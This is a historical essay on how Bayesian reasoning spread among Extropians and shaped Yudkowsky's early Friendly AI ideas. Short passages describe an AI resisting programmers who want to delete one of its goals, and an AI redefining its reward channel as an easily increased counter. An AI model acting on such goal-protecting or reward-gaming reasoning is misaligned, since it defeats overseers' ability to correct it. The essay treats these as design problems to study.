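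The same effect appears with a single coin. Suppose ten tosses give six heads. In one model the coin is fair, and in a more flexible model every bias is equally likely beforehand. The flexible model can fit the tosses better, with a bias of 0.6, but the probability it gives them is an average over all biases. The fair-coin model gives the exact sequence of tosses a probability of about 0.00098 and the flexible model gives it 0.00043, so the tosses favor the simpler model by slightly more than 2 to 1. If nine of the ten tosses are heads, the flexible model's average is 0.0091, and the tosses favor it by about 9 to 1.

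This was a partial answer to Daniel Ust, who asked the Extropians in 1999 why anyone should prefer Ockham's razor to reading tea leaves. A flexible theory spreads its probability over many outcomes, so it gains less support when one of them occurs. The answer is only partial because the averages depend on the prior over settings, which someone has to choose.

In *AutoClass*, Cheeseman, Kelly and colleagues (1988) reported that the program had found unsuspected classes in several large databases. Morris adds that it also found many classes that investigators already knew.

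Hanson and colleagues acknowledged that their program fell well short of the theory, in which an agent lists the possible states of the world, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility. They assumed that the truth lay within a small family of models, which they said was almost certainly false. They set some priors using statistics from the data the program was about to analyse, and called this cheating. They would "search until we tire", though better classifications almost certainly remained. They also couldn't see how to account for the time the calculation itself took, a problem Jaynes could ignore because nobody had to build his robot. A reasoner who wonders whether further thought is worth the time has to spend time thinking about that, and so on in "a crippling infinite regress".

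### Agreeing to disagree

Hanson then did a doctorate at Caltech, and his dissertation dealt partly with persistent disagreement. On the Extropians list he used Bayesianism to criticise the way people argue. He started from a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. If two Bayesians have the same prior, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge (each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows, and so on), then those credences must be equal. In a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes, Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

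For example, someone draws one of nine cards numbered 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob want to know whether it is either the 3 or the 4. Alice learns only whether the card is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in the group 1–4, in the group 5–8, or is the 9. Each knows the three possible hints the other could have received. The card drawn is the 1.

Alice announces a probability of 1/3, since one of her three possible cards qualifies. Bob announces 1/2. Alice then repeats 1/3, from which Bob can infer that her hint was 1–3. If it had been 4–6, his announcement would have shown her that the card was the 4, and she would have said 1. Bob therefore changes his answer to 1/3. They now agree, though neither has told the other their hint.

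In August 1998, in a thread about scepticism towards cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney objected that people might believe many others are stubbornly irrational. They would then form groups that share opinions and ignore everyone else, much as people do in the real world. Hanson replied that people can also exchange opinions about who is rational. He imagined a mind with a simple rational core that judges how reliable the rest of the mind is. Two such cores would have no more excuse for a lasting disagreement about reliability than about anything else, so he concluded that the irrationality behind lasting disagreements must go very deep.

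In the same message Hanson said that others had originated the argument and that he had only extended it to agents with limited computing power. He later published a version of this extension in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson, 2003). It concerns agents who want to be Bayesians but can't do all the calculations. If they accept certain simple consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a fact only if they also disagree about their average error. Since that average doesn't depend on the state of the world, the disagreement can't ultimately come from different information about the world.

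The argument resumed in May 2001, when list members discussed a draft of Hanson's paper with Cowen. The common prior caused most of the trouble. One member found that part of the paper the hardest to understand, and Hanson answered, with a smiley, that this was probably because it was "the weakest part of our argument". He explained that the paper showed that its assumptions together conflict with what people do, but not which assumption was wrong. This surprised Finney, who had read the draft as strongly rejecting the assumption that people seek the truth.

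A few days later Curt Adams, another member, attacked the common prior directly. He derived that if two agents start with different priors, and each then takes the other's prior into account, their credences will still differ except in unusual circumstances. Hanson (2001), in *Opinions as Evidence*, accepted the derivation but denied that it contradicted anything he had said, because Aumann's theorem assumes that agents share a prior. He also pointed to another of his papers, in which agents who reason about the origins of their priors can end up with common ones.

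Hanson was right that Adams had not refuted the theorem, but Adams's point makes the theorem much less useful for criticising real people. Two doctors with different priors for a disease can tell each other everything they know and still disagree. Jaynes would have said that one of them must have reasoned badly, since on his view the same information fixes the same probabilities. His view therefore supplies the common prior, the premise that Hanson had most trouble defending, but Hanson didn't appeal to Jaynes in this exchange. The common prior was a standard assumption in economics, and the Extropians got this part of their Bayesianism from economists.

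Finney also wanted to know what two people should do when they find that they disagree. The procedure in "We Can't Disagree Forever", one of the papers Hanson cited, seemed impractical to him because it required such detailed knowledge of the world. He suggested that both parties keep records of how often they had been right at each level of confidence, and accept the belief of whoever had the better record. As a rough rule, they could compare scores on Idea Futures. Aaronson later proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two Bayesians with a common prior can come close to agreement in a conversation of reasonable length, using feasible computations. His proof answers part of Finney's worry but still assumes the common prior.

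Hanson concluded that if a disagreement persists, at least one party is not fully rational and informed, and he told his readers to suspect themselves first. The Extropians were an unlikely audience for this advice. Marginal Revolution's *That was then, this is now, Robin Hanson edition* (2025) quotes Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, in which Hanson recalls the Extropians' parties in Palo Alto. He said the guests thought of themselves as people who could see where the future was going, while "other people didn't get it".

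The advice also fits badly with More's pancritical rationalism. A critical rationalist can defend a conjecture for years against an equally able opponent, and both may learn more if neither gives way too soon. Hanson's advice concerned what people should believe, so they could still defend an unlikely theory for the sake of argument. But he asked them to treat a lasting disagreement as a sign of error, whereas the *Principles* treated it as a normal part of criticism. He seems to have won over at least one of his questioners, Finney, who by 2005 was defending the no-disagreement argument himself, using an imaginary case in which both people start with identical biases and beliefs.

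### An unfinished book online

Jaynes's own book reached the list as a free download. The version then online was labeled "Fragmentary Edition of March 1996" on its title page. On 29 January 1999 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who posted often, linked to it among the week's "fun articles (and books)" and warned that pieces were missing. Michael Nielsen, a physicist at Caltech, replied that Jaynes had died, so the book would never be completed.

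Amara Graps, an astronomer who studied interplanetary dust at a Max Planck institute in Heidelberg, corrected him the next day. She had attended MaxEnt '98, the eighteenth workshop on maximum entropy and Bayesian methods, which the organisers had dedicated to Jaynes. In *Jaynes/Bayes*, Graps (1999) reported that Jaynes's former student Larry Bretthorst was preparing handwritten manuscripts for publication. Bretthorst had not yet decided whether to fill the gaps in his own words or cut the incomplete chapters. Graps expected a book before long, mostly in Jaynes's words, and it came out four years later.

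The rest of her message introduced Bayesian methods with examples from astronomy. A frequentist describes the uncertainty of a measurement by imagining many repetitions of it. But a gamma-ray burst happens once, and the astronomer wants to know how uncertain to be about the one set of data that exists. The same problem arises with the large-scale structure of the universe, since nobody can observe other universes for comparison. Graps recommended papers by the astronomer Tom Loredo, 200 pages of lecture notes from CERN and Bretthorst's website, where readers could find Jaynes's book. She called herself a newcomer who hadn't yet learned enough to use the methods in her own work.

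Graps didn't mention Popper in this message. Her opponents, like most of Jaynes's, were frequentists, and she even listed "scientific conjecture" among the kinds of prior knowledge that a Bayesian may use. A follower of Bartley could have taken from it only a new way to analyse data. Three years later she was presenting Bayesianism as a rival to Popper, drawing mainly on a different book.

### Popper against Bayes

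The list's critics of Popper at first argued without Bayes. In September 2000 Stirling Westrup told the list that a book by Popper he had borrowed in 1990 had made him "a dedicated Popperian". Ust replied that he admired Popper too, but thought falsificationism was "merely part of the toolbox, not the whole shebang". That sounds like epistemic pluralism, although Ust believed that all knowledge has a foundation in the senses. He added that he had already advertised his essay against pancritical rationalism on the list and had "got little reaction".

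The direct clash came on 24 May 2002, in a long argument about how to use the Extropian Principles. Pat Fallon wrote that people should ask how they can detect and correct error instead of how they know they are right. He said that all theories are tentative and that a proper scientific theory makes predictions that could turn out false. An hour and a half later, Graps replied with several paragraphs from *Scientific Reasoning* (1989) by Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, philosophers at the London School of Economics, where Popper had taught.

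The passage that Graps (2002) copied out in *Popper vs. Bayesian statistics* is about theories of chance. No series of tosses can contradict the theory that a coin is fair, for example, because even a thousand heads in a row are possible with a fair coin. Yet scientists do reject such theories. Popper suggested that they decide to treat extremely improbable events as if the theory had ruled them out. Howson and Urbach objected that extremely improbable events happen all the time. Any particular sequence of ten thousand tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰, so if improbability were enough to refute a theory, every long series of tosses would refute the theory that the coin is fair.

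Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer, thought this reasoning was confused. He argued that what matters in science is whether someone specified the improbable pattern in advance. If he announced that his "Kryptonite scanner" would arrange the atoms in a litre of gas into the flag of East Timor at midnight, and it did, everyone would take this as strong evidence that the machine works, even though that arrangement is no less probable than any other.

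Broderick's reply successfully defends much of Popper's position. A falsificationist can decide before tossing the coin to reject the theory that it is fair if the number of heads falls outside the range 4,800 to 5,200. With a fair coin, this will happen in only about one series in 16,000. Graps had run out of time and stopped copying Howson and Urbach just where they turned to Popper's own rule for deciding how improbable a result must be to reject a theory. Her readers therefore saw their attack on his principle but not their attack on his method.

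But Broderick then added a case that favors the Bayesians. If the flag appeared 46.83 hours late, he wrote, people would suspect that the machine worked with a delay. Nobody had predicted that pattern for that time, so a strict rule that counts only patterns announced in advance would exclude it. Bayes' rule explains people's suspicion, because a flag, even a late one, is far more probable if the scanner has some effect than if the atoms are moving at random. An event's improbability on one theory tells us little until we compare it with the event's probability on another.

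On the day Graps answered Fallon, Sandberg used Bayes' rule on the list without attacking anyone. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had asked whether you should judge a stranger by the group he belongs to when you have no time to learn more. Sandberg replied with a formula that combines the probability that the stranger has some trait, given his group, with how bad each possible mistake would be. He admitted that nobody calculates this in an emergency, and that people rely instead on estimates their brains have built up from experience.

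Wei Dai had also asked how to derive an answer from the Extropian Principles, and Sandberg fitted his calculation to them one by one. Under Practical Optimism he suggested that Extropians might have "somewhat more optimistic priors than others", though he thought that principle was more about how to act. Jaynes would have found optimistic priors absurd, since he thought priors should reflect information, not temperament. Sandberg was evidently happy to use Bayesian methods within More's Principles, which he described as a moral framework that left such technical choices open.

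When Lee Corbin asked Graps in July what point she had meant to make with the extract, she wrote that Popper's falsification and Bayesian logic "don't overlap" and are two different ways of looking at the world. She had stopped giving weight to Popper's logical ideas, and had heard people say that Bayesianism makes falsification obsolete. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because Bayesianism could make falsification obsolete only by doing the same job. It does that job in Jaynes's system, where a refuted theory is one whose probability has fallen to zero.

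Graps said Howson and Urbach had changed her mind. They were subjective Bayesians, closer to de Finetti than to Jaynes, but she suggested Jaynes as further reading. She said she had a stack of papers and many notes on the subject, but was leaving for two conferences the next day and had to keep postponing what she wanted to say.

Corbin (2002), in *Popper, PCR, and Bayesianism*, conceded that Popper had probably pushed falsification too far. But he thought that one of the main purposes of a theory is to explain, and recommended the physicist David Deutsch on the subject. This point about explanation was the best argument on Popper's side. A table that extends the pattern of past tides may predict next week's tides as well as a theory of the Moon's gravity does, but only the theory explains why there are tides. A Bayesian can reply that the theory also predicts tides in ports the table doesn't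 cover, so it can fail more tests and gains more support by passing them. That accounts for some of the theory's advantage, though probably not everything people want from an explanation. Peter McCluskey and a member posting as "scerir" replied to Corbin, but on a different point.

Corbin objected to "Bayesian view of everything", an essay by the physicist Carlton Caves that Graps had recommended. Caves held that entropy, the quantity physicists use to describe disorder in matter, is subjective. Corbin thought this misleading at best. If entropy depends on what someone knows, he argued, then either things without minds can be subjective or the working of the universe depends on consciousness. scerir (2002) replied that in quantum physics even the fullest possible information about a system leaves some questions open, which is why physicists like Caves find Bayesianism interesting. The reply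 was correct but did not address Corbin's objection.

McCluskey said that the observer in Caves's argument needs no special kind of mind, any more than Einstein's observers do in relativity. Corbin replied that relativity isn't subjective. A fast particle from space decays more slowly than we would expect, and a calculation in the particle's frame of reference predicts the same events as one made from the ground. He asked whether McCluskey could defend Caves's claim that entropy is subjective.

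McCluskey was right that entropy can depend on the observer without the observer being conscious. Suppose a partition separates two gases in a box, and only one of two machines can tell the gases apart. Only that machine can extract work by letting them mix, so it makes sense for the machines' designers to assign the box different entropies. But Corbin had found a weakness in the comparison with Einstein. In relativity, a formula converts one observer's measurements into another's, whereas no formula converts one state of knowledge into another unless somebody supplies the missing facts.

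By August the thread had moved from Bayes to Ust's old question about foundations. Two years earlier Ust had asked for reactions to his essay and received none. When he mentioned this, Chris Hibbert replied. Ust held that sense perception is the foundation of all knowledge. Hibbert answered that perception is an imperfect tool, like language, and that people study optical illusions to learn where it fails. Corbin thought that the urge to find foundations came partly from envy of mathematics. In the last exchanges Rafal Smigrodzki described an inborn sense of number that lets infants notice when the number of objects in front of them is not what it should be. This sense is rather like a prior supplied by evolution, but Ust did not mention Bayes when he discussed it in his reply of 24 September.

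Popper's decline by then is easy to overestimate. Graps had given up his logic, but Fallon, Broderick, Corbin and Hibbert were still defending some part of it. The list's archive shows what people posted, when, and whom they answered, but not how many readers downloaded Jaynes's book or what was said at the parties in Palo Alto. Silence is especially hard to interpret. Graps didn't reply to Corbin at length, but she was travelling, and people who drop out of an argument may have changed their minds or just lost interest. The few who enjoy arguing about the theory of knowledge may also be unlike most people on the list.

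The archive does record changes in individuals. On 29 August 2002, on the SL4 mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky described "a small but growing movement in science" to replace Popper's view of proof with a Bayesian one. In July 2003, members of the Extropians list were asking each other for harder problems to solve with Bayes' theorem. Corbin, who a year earlier had doubted that anyone should want a Bayesian view of everything, joined in. He praised Jaynes's polemics, called him "quite the guy", and said he had to get the book.

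## Yudkowsky turns Bayes from a tool into a law, 2000 to 2005

Eliezer Yudkowsky had written Bayes' rule into a plan for a superhuman AI two years before Lee Corbin decided he had to get Jaynes's book. MIRI published the plan in June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001). "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for a superhuman AI built to have goals that are good for people. He expected programmers to make mistakes about what those goals should be, and used Bayes' rule to give the AI a reason to let them correct it.

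### Goals as hypotheses

An AI that is certain of its goals has a motive to protect them. Suppose it has three goals and the programmers want to delete the third. Its future self will pursue only two of those goals if it lets them, but all three if it stops them, so stopping them better serves its present goals.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness really is, much as a scientist treats a theory, and to treat the programmers' statements as evidence. In his example the AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. He imagined 100,000 possible worlds and counted those in which the programmers would say each thing:

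| | Say "Friendly" | Say "unFriendly" | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Action is unFriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Credence that it is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

A word from the programmers is almost conclusive evidence of whether an action is good. Even their silence is slight evidence in the action's favour, because they are more likely to speak up about something bad. An AI that is 90% sure of its goals also has a reason to keep listening, because its goals may be wrong and it would lose the chance to learn this from the programmers if it cut them off.

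The scheme is clever, but it depends mostly on the numbers in the table, which the programmers have to supply. Yudkowsky saw part of this difficulty. The AI believes that the programmers are reliable because they told it so, but unreliable programmers would say the same thing, so the claim is hardly evidence. If the AI has any independent reason to distrust them, no amount of reassurance will remove it. He also warned that a program might merely strengthen a goal whenever someone typed "Friendly". Its real goal would then be to have the word typed, and "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one".

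In the glossary of the same work, he explained Bayes' rule with a medical test, then wrote that in ideal reasoning the rule governs the link "between all sensory information and all beliefs". He also suggested that it could replace pain and pleasure. Every action carries a prediction that it will serve some goal, so when the action fails, the AI gets evidence against the prediction and becomes less inclined to repeat the action, without needing a separate mechanism for punishment.

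### What he remembered

Yudkowsky later described his conversion in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (Yudkowsky 2008), which begins with a puzzle. A mathematician mentions that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys?

If a mother of two says that at least one of her children is a boy, the usual answer for the probability that both are boys is 1/3. There are four equally likely families (boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl), her statement rules out the last, and one of the remaining three has two boys. Yudkowsky objected that a mother with one of each could just as well have mentioned the girl. If such a mother mentions the boy with probability q, the probability of two boys is 1/(1 + 2q). The usual answer is correct if q is 1, as it would be if someone had asked her whether she had a boy. Yudkowsky had no reason to expect her to prefer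 mentioning either sex, so he set q to 1/2, which makes the probability of two boys 1/2.

Someone told Yudkowsky that this was the Bayesian answer, and that orthodox statisticians would say 1/3 because q was too subjective to estimate. He was astonished that there could be any kind of statistics other than Bayesian. But the other person had defended frequentism badly. A frequentist who imagined a long series of such mothers would also need to know how often they mention the boy. Frequentists care a great deal about how data came to be reported, as in Jaynes's example of the two medical researchers. The puzzle shows why it matters where evidence comes from, but it doesn't favour either school.

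Yudkowsky wrote that at that stage he thought of probability theory "as a tool rather than a law". He was collecting techniques for building an AI, and Bayes' rule was a neat one that worked surprisingly often.

Yudkowsky's next step came from the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who studied the systematic errors people make in judging probabilities. He found their results mentioned on a web page, could hardly believe them, and wrote to the page's author, who sent him a scan of a 1973 paper. He had no easy access to a university library and tried to make do with what was online, so he didn't go on to read the standard collection on the subject. Emil Gilliam, annoyed by this habit, bought him the book.

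The psychologists used Bayes' rule as the standard of correct reasoning, which Yudkowsky says moved him part of the way towards Jaynes. It probably shouldn't have moved him very far. In a typical experiment of this kind, the question includes how common a disease is, and a frequentist would also use Bayes' rule to answer it. People's mistakes on such questions aren't evidence about which prior to use when there is no frequency data.

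Jaynes's *Probability Theory* completed Yudkowsky's shift from treating Bayes as a tool to treating it as a law. He admired how Jaynes would derive a result in several ways to show that they agreed, and then find the faulty step in other people's conflicting answers. In Yudkowsky's view, Jaynes had given "not an answer, but *the* answer", and he came to see probability theory as "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox". He thought a program might have to approximate the rules, because exact calculation takes too long, but that it would always do less well than they allow.

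This goes further than the mathematics, since Cox's theorem applies only to people who accept its premises. Jaynes's book also suited Yudkowsky because it was a free download, and he was a young man who read what was online. Howson and Urbach's book, which had persuaded Amara Graps, was not free to download.

### Checking the story

Yudkowsky warns that he remembers why things happened to him but often not in what order, let alone in what year. He isn't sure whether he read Jaynes before or after he realised how badly he had underestimated the problem of Friendly AI.

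Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary is hard to reconcile with his memory of treating Bayes as a mere tool. It describes a rule that governs every belief of an ideal reasoner, which is already something like a law. He doesn't mention Jaynes in the entries on Bayes, and his only account of priors is that they presumably come from hypotheses confirmed earlier. So he seems to have seen Bayes as a law, at least for beliefs, before his writing about it shows any sign of Jaynes.

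By August 2002 Yudkowsky was well known for his enthusiasm for Bayes's theorem on SL4, the mailing list he had founded to discuss superhuman AI. Christian L., a member of the list, quoted Yudkowsky's claim to see the theorem flowing beneath all cognition "like blood beneath skin", and doubted that Yudkowsky understood it. He set him a problem from an elementary textbook. In a country where 10% of the people are Xs and the rest are Ys, 80% of Xs but only 1% of Ys are tall. How likely is a tall stranger to be an X? In a reply that didn't mention Jaynes, Yudkowsky answered 80/89, or about 90%, and said he didn't know what the question was meant to prove.

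His ideas about how to build a mind changed more slowly. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) he still described intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised processes, arranged in five levels from code up to deliberation. This agrees with his recollection that he once denied that there were mathematical laws of intelligence. Most likely, he took Bayes as the standard for beliefs by 2001 and as a guide to designing minds only later, and afterwards remembered the two changes as one. He was already using Bayes's rule, so Jaynes probably gave him a reason to treat it as binding.

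### Falsification as a special case

The reply to Christian L. included part of Yudkowsky's unfinished introduction to the theorem, which explained that a test result slides the prior up or down rather than replacing it. He used the same image in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem* (Yudkowsky 2003), which is mostly a lesson built around breast-cancer screening. Towards the end, he wrote that a "Bayesian revolution" in the sciences was displacing Popper's philosophy of science.

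Yudkowsky's argument uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose your credence in a theory is 50%, and the theory gives a result a 99.9% probability while its rivals give it 50%. If the result occurs, the ratio is about 2 and your credence rises to 67%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 1/500 and your credence falls to 0.2%. Yudkowsky concluded that Popper was right to see a difference between successful and failed predictions, but wrong to treat it as a difference of kind rather than degree.

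He also derived a version of Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable. If a result would raise your credence in a theory, its absence must lower your credence, so counting both in the theory's favour is a mathematical error.

This explains a good deal of Popper's practical advice, but "falsification is much stronger than confirmation" isn't true in general. If the result in the example had only one chance in a thousand under the rival theories, success would raise your credence from 50% to 99.9%, and failure would lower it to 0.1%. Popper most valued risky predictions like this, and under Bayes' rule their success and failure change your credence by almost the same amount.

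Yudkowsky answered that nobody can know that a result is so improbable under every rival theory, because nobody can list all the rivals. Newton's theory of gravity passed its tests for two centuries before Einstein's turned out to predict the same successes. The point is correct but awkward for Bayesians, because they need the probability of the evidence if the theory is false, and that depends partly on how probable the evidence is under theories nobody has thought of.

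Yudkowsky's joking answer to beginners who wondered where priors originally come from was "Never ask that question." He then said more seriously that priors are true or false and that one can check them against reality. That works for the share of women who have breast cancer, which someone can count. Jaynes, who spent much of his career on where priors come from, would have called that share a frequency and the prior a description of what a person knows.

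### The logarithmic score

The sequel, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (Yudkowsky 2005), is more ambitious. It opens with a fable in which a physics teacher turns round a metal plate next to a radiator before class, so that the cool side faces the radiator and the warm side faces away. To explain the temperatures, the students suggest air currents or odd patterns in the metal, and none of them writes that the result seems impossible. Their explanations are so vague that they would fit any outcome, and Yudkowsky wanted a way to measure that vagueness.

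He proposed to score people on the probability they gave to whatever actually happened. A good rule should make honesty the best policy, and many obvious ones don't. If the score is simply the probability, someone who believes that a light will flash red 60% of the time does best by claiming 100%. Yudkowsky added a second requirement, that two predictions should earn the same total whether one scores them separately or as a single joint prediction. Suppose you give green 60% on the first flash and then blue 25% on the second. You have given the sequence 60% × 25% = 15%, so the score for 15% has to equal the score for 60% plus the score for 25%. Only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition in this way:

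Score = log₂ P(what happened)

With base 2 the unit is the bit. All scores are zero or negative, and zero is perfect. Consider someone who believes a claim with 70% credence and wonders what to report:

| Report | Score if true | Score if false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −1.10 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −2.00 |

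The expected score weights the two outcomes by her real credence, so for an honest report it is 0.7 × (−0.51) + 0.3 × (−1.74) = −0.88 bits. Claiming 90% would lower it to −1.10, which is worse than the −1 bit she would get by claiming 50%. Claiming certainty risks a score of minus infinity, so by this standard nobody should be certain of anything. The honest expected score is the negative of Shannon's entropy, which Jaynes used to choose priors.

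Yudkowsky's derivation resembles Cox's. Both start from a demand that two routes give the same answer, turn it into an equation and find essentially one solution. In both, someone who doesn't share the demand need not accept the solution. Statisticians often use squared errors instead, which also reward honesty if they are summed over all the possible outcomes. Yudkowsky rejected squared errors because they lack his second property. The version he described depends only on the probability given to the colour that flashes, and it rewards honesty with two colours but not with the three in his own example. If red, blue and green flash 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, reporting about 61%, 35% and 3% gives the best expected score. The mistake helps his case, because with three or more outcomes the logarithm is essentially the only rule that depends on that probability alone and still rewards honesty.

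The score also gives a reason to reject the view that rationality means modesty. Someone who says 50% to each of ten yes-or-no questions will be right half the time, as she predicted, but will score −10 bits. Someone who claims 90% each time and gets two wrong is overconfident but scores higher, at −7.9, because she knows something about the subject. If she had claimed 80%, which matched her accuracy, she would have scored −7.2.

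Yudkowsky then used the same arithmetic to explain why scientists like bold theories. In his example, an experiment yields a whole number from 0 to 99. A precise theory gives 90% to the number 51, while a vaguer one spreads 90% evenly over the fifties, 9% for each number. If the result is 51, the evidence favours the precise theory by 10 to 1. But there are a hundred such precise theories and only ten vague ones, so if the two kinds start out equally credible, each precise theory has a tenth of the prior probability of each vague one. The first 51 therefore makes the two theories equally probable, and a second puts the precise one ahead by 10 to 1. Popper had said that scientists should want improbable theories, which sounds perverse to a Bayesian. On Yudkowsky's account, bold theories do start out improbable, and scientists value them because they can gain probability so quickly.

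Yudkowsky admitted that his standard for a good explanation was too strict. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could not have burned for more than about 40 million years. Darwin's followers, who had no comparable mathematics, thought evolution needed far longer. Kelvin's precise model was wrong because nobody knew about nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky called theories like early Darwinism "semitechnical" and accepted that they can earn high scores by being right roughly 80% of the time. He needed this exception for his own views about superhuman AI, which offered few predictions that anyone could yet score.

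### The Popperian reply

Some of Popper's admirers thought that Yudkowsky had misrepresented him. Yudkowsky had attributed to Popper the idea that theories can be "definitely falsified, but never definitely confirmed". A user called curi objected in *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper*, posted in 2011 on LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky had founded. According to curi, Popper thought that all knowledge is fallible, including the knowledge that a theory has failed a test. Curi said that Jaynes had made the same mistake, and accused both men of dismissing Popper without having read him.

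curi is right about the history, but the correction doesn't help Popper's case much, because a Bayesian can easily allow for faulty tests. If the instruments give a wrong reading once in a hundred times, a true theory will sometimes seem to fail, and the likelihood ratio will be small but not zero. A falsification that may itself be mistaken looks more like Yudkowsky's version than a conclusive one would.

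The more serious objection is that Yudkowsky reproduced Popper's advice while ignoring his main claim, that evidence never supports a theory. Jaynes's policeman concludes that the masked man is a thief, and Jaynes asks the reader to grant that this conclusion has some validity. But curi refused, and asked what "X supports Y" means beyond "X is consistent with Y". A Bayesian would answer that a coin landing heads is consistent with a patient having cancer but doesn't support the diagnosis, because heads is just as likely if she is healthy. But this answer assumes that hypotheses have probabilities, which the two sides dispute.

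The discussion went badly. Commenters asked curi to say which of Cox's assumptions he rejected and to give one concrete case where Bayes fails and Popper succeeds. He replied that a proper understanding of Popper would take about twenty books.

### The only way to build it

Yudkowsky drew a lesson for engineering from Jaynes. He had asked other people who hoped to build AI how they would make it safe, and no two agreed, which reminded him of frequentists inventing new statistical methods. When they said they couldn't see why a plan would fail, he thought they were only reporting their own ignorance, and he realised he had been doing the same. So he resolved to accept a design for Friendly AI only if he understood the problem well enough to see that he "could not do it in any other way", a phrase he took from a fantasy novel by Ursula Le Guin. By his own account, none of his old theories came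 close to this standard, and he discarded them all.

The resolution breaks sharply with the experimental spirit of the *Extropian Principles*. Max More wanted people to try many things and correct their mistakes, but Yudkowsky had come to think that nobody would survive a serious mistake with superhuman AI. If that is true, it is a strong reason to demand assurance that a plan will work, rather than just a plausible plan. But Yudkowsky asked for a single correct answer. Engineers can build a safe bridge in many ways, and they need to know only that theirs will stand. Jaynes could hope for a single answer because he had written down a few requirements and had a theorem about what follows from them, but nobody had such a list for Friendly AI.

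*Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky 2005), which Yudkowsky sent to SL4 on 21 January, applies the *Technical Explanation* to AI safety. A good technical model puts nearly all its probability on a few outcomes, so he wanted assurance in the form of a model of the AI that puts nearly all its probability on Friendly outcomes. He thought the way to get this was to find an invariant, a property that the AI could prove it would keep however often it rewrote itself. He compared this to the engineer Eric Drexler's design for molecular machinery, in which careful calculation brought the chance of failure in one component down to 10⁻⁶⁴.

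Yudkowsky knew that a proof might be worthless. An AI could provably keep the goal of maximising its reward channel, then redefine that channel as an internal counter that is easy to increase, and the theorem would still hold. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, another of his essays for MIRI, lists building an AI that perfectly preserves an invariant its programmers misunderstood as one of the easier ways to wipe out humanity.

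Somebody therefore has to check the invariant against what the programmers meant. Yudkowsky returned to something like his idea of 2001, and wanted the AI to treat its programmers as fallible people whose intentions it had to work out. He hoped for near certainty about how the code and chips would behave, but would settle for "say, 90% probability" that the invariant matched human intentions.

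## The expected utility maximiser becomes the model of AI, 2000 to 2014

Yudkowsky's plans for Friendly AI assumed that a superhuman AI would have a definite goal and try to keep it. Jaynes's theory gives no reason to expect this, because his robot only forms beliefs. Writers on AI risk had to add a theory of choice, which they took from economics. By 2014 their standard picture of a powerful AI was an expected utility maximiser, which scores every outcome and picks the action with the highest average score.

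### The von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when someone's choices under risk look as if that person were maximising an average score. They considered choices between lotteries, such as a 30% chance of a car and a 70% chance of nothing. Write L ≽ M if an agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and pL + (1 − p)N for a lottery that leads to L with probability p and otherwise to N. Economists now usually state four axioms:

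- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above zero.

Any agent that satisfies all four has a utility function U, and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof constructs U from the agent's own choices. It assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, say a car, and 0 to the worst, getting nothing. By continuity, some chance of winning the car is exactly as good to the agent as having a bicycle for certain. If that chance is 30%, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3. If the agent then faces a coin toss between the bicycle and nothing, by independence it can swap the bicycle for a 30% chance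 of the car. The coin toss is therefore exactly as good as a 15% chance of the car, so the agent prefers a 20% chance of the car to the coin toss. Every lottery over these outcomes reduces in this way to some chance of the car, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

The theorem is only about the pattern of an agent's choices. The agent need not calculate anything, and its utility can depend on anything, including the number of paperclips in the universe. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from axioms about choice, so economists could derive Bayesian credences without Cox's theorem.

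### The money pump and Hanson's villages

Why should anyone obey the axioms? Economists usually answer by showing what can happen to an agent that breaks them. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the better item. It starts with B and $100:

| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and $1 | A | $99 |
| 2 | A and $1 | C | $98 |
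| 3 | C and $1 | B | $97 |

The agent liked every trade, but it ends up with B again and $3 less. A dealer can repeat the cycle until the agent has no money left. This is a coherence argument like de Finetti's, but about preferences instead of credences.

The money pump works only against an agent with circular preferences. It gives no reason to accept completeness, since an agent that can't rank two items may decline to trade them. The dealer also needs an agent that doesn't see where the trades are leading. An agent that remembers having B two trades ago can refuse the third trade and keep its circular preferences.

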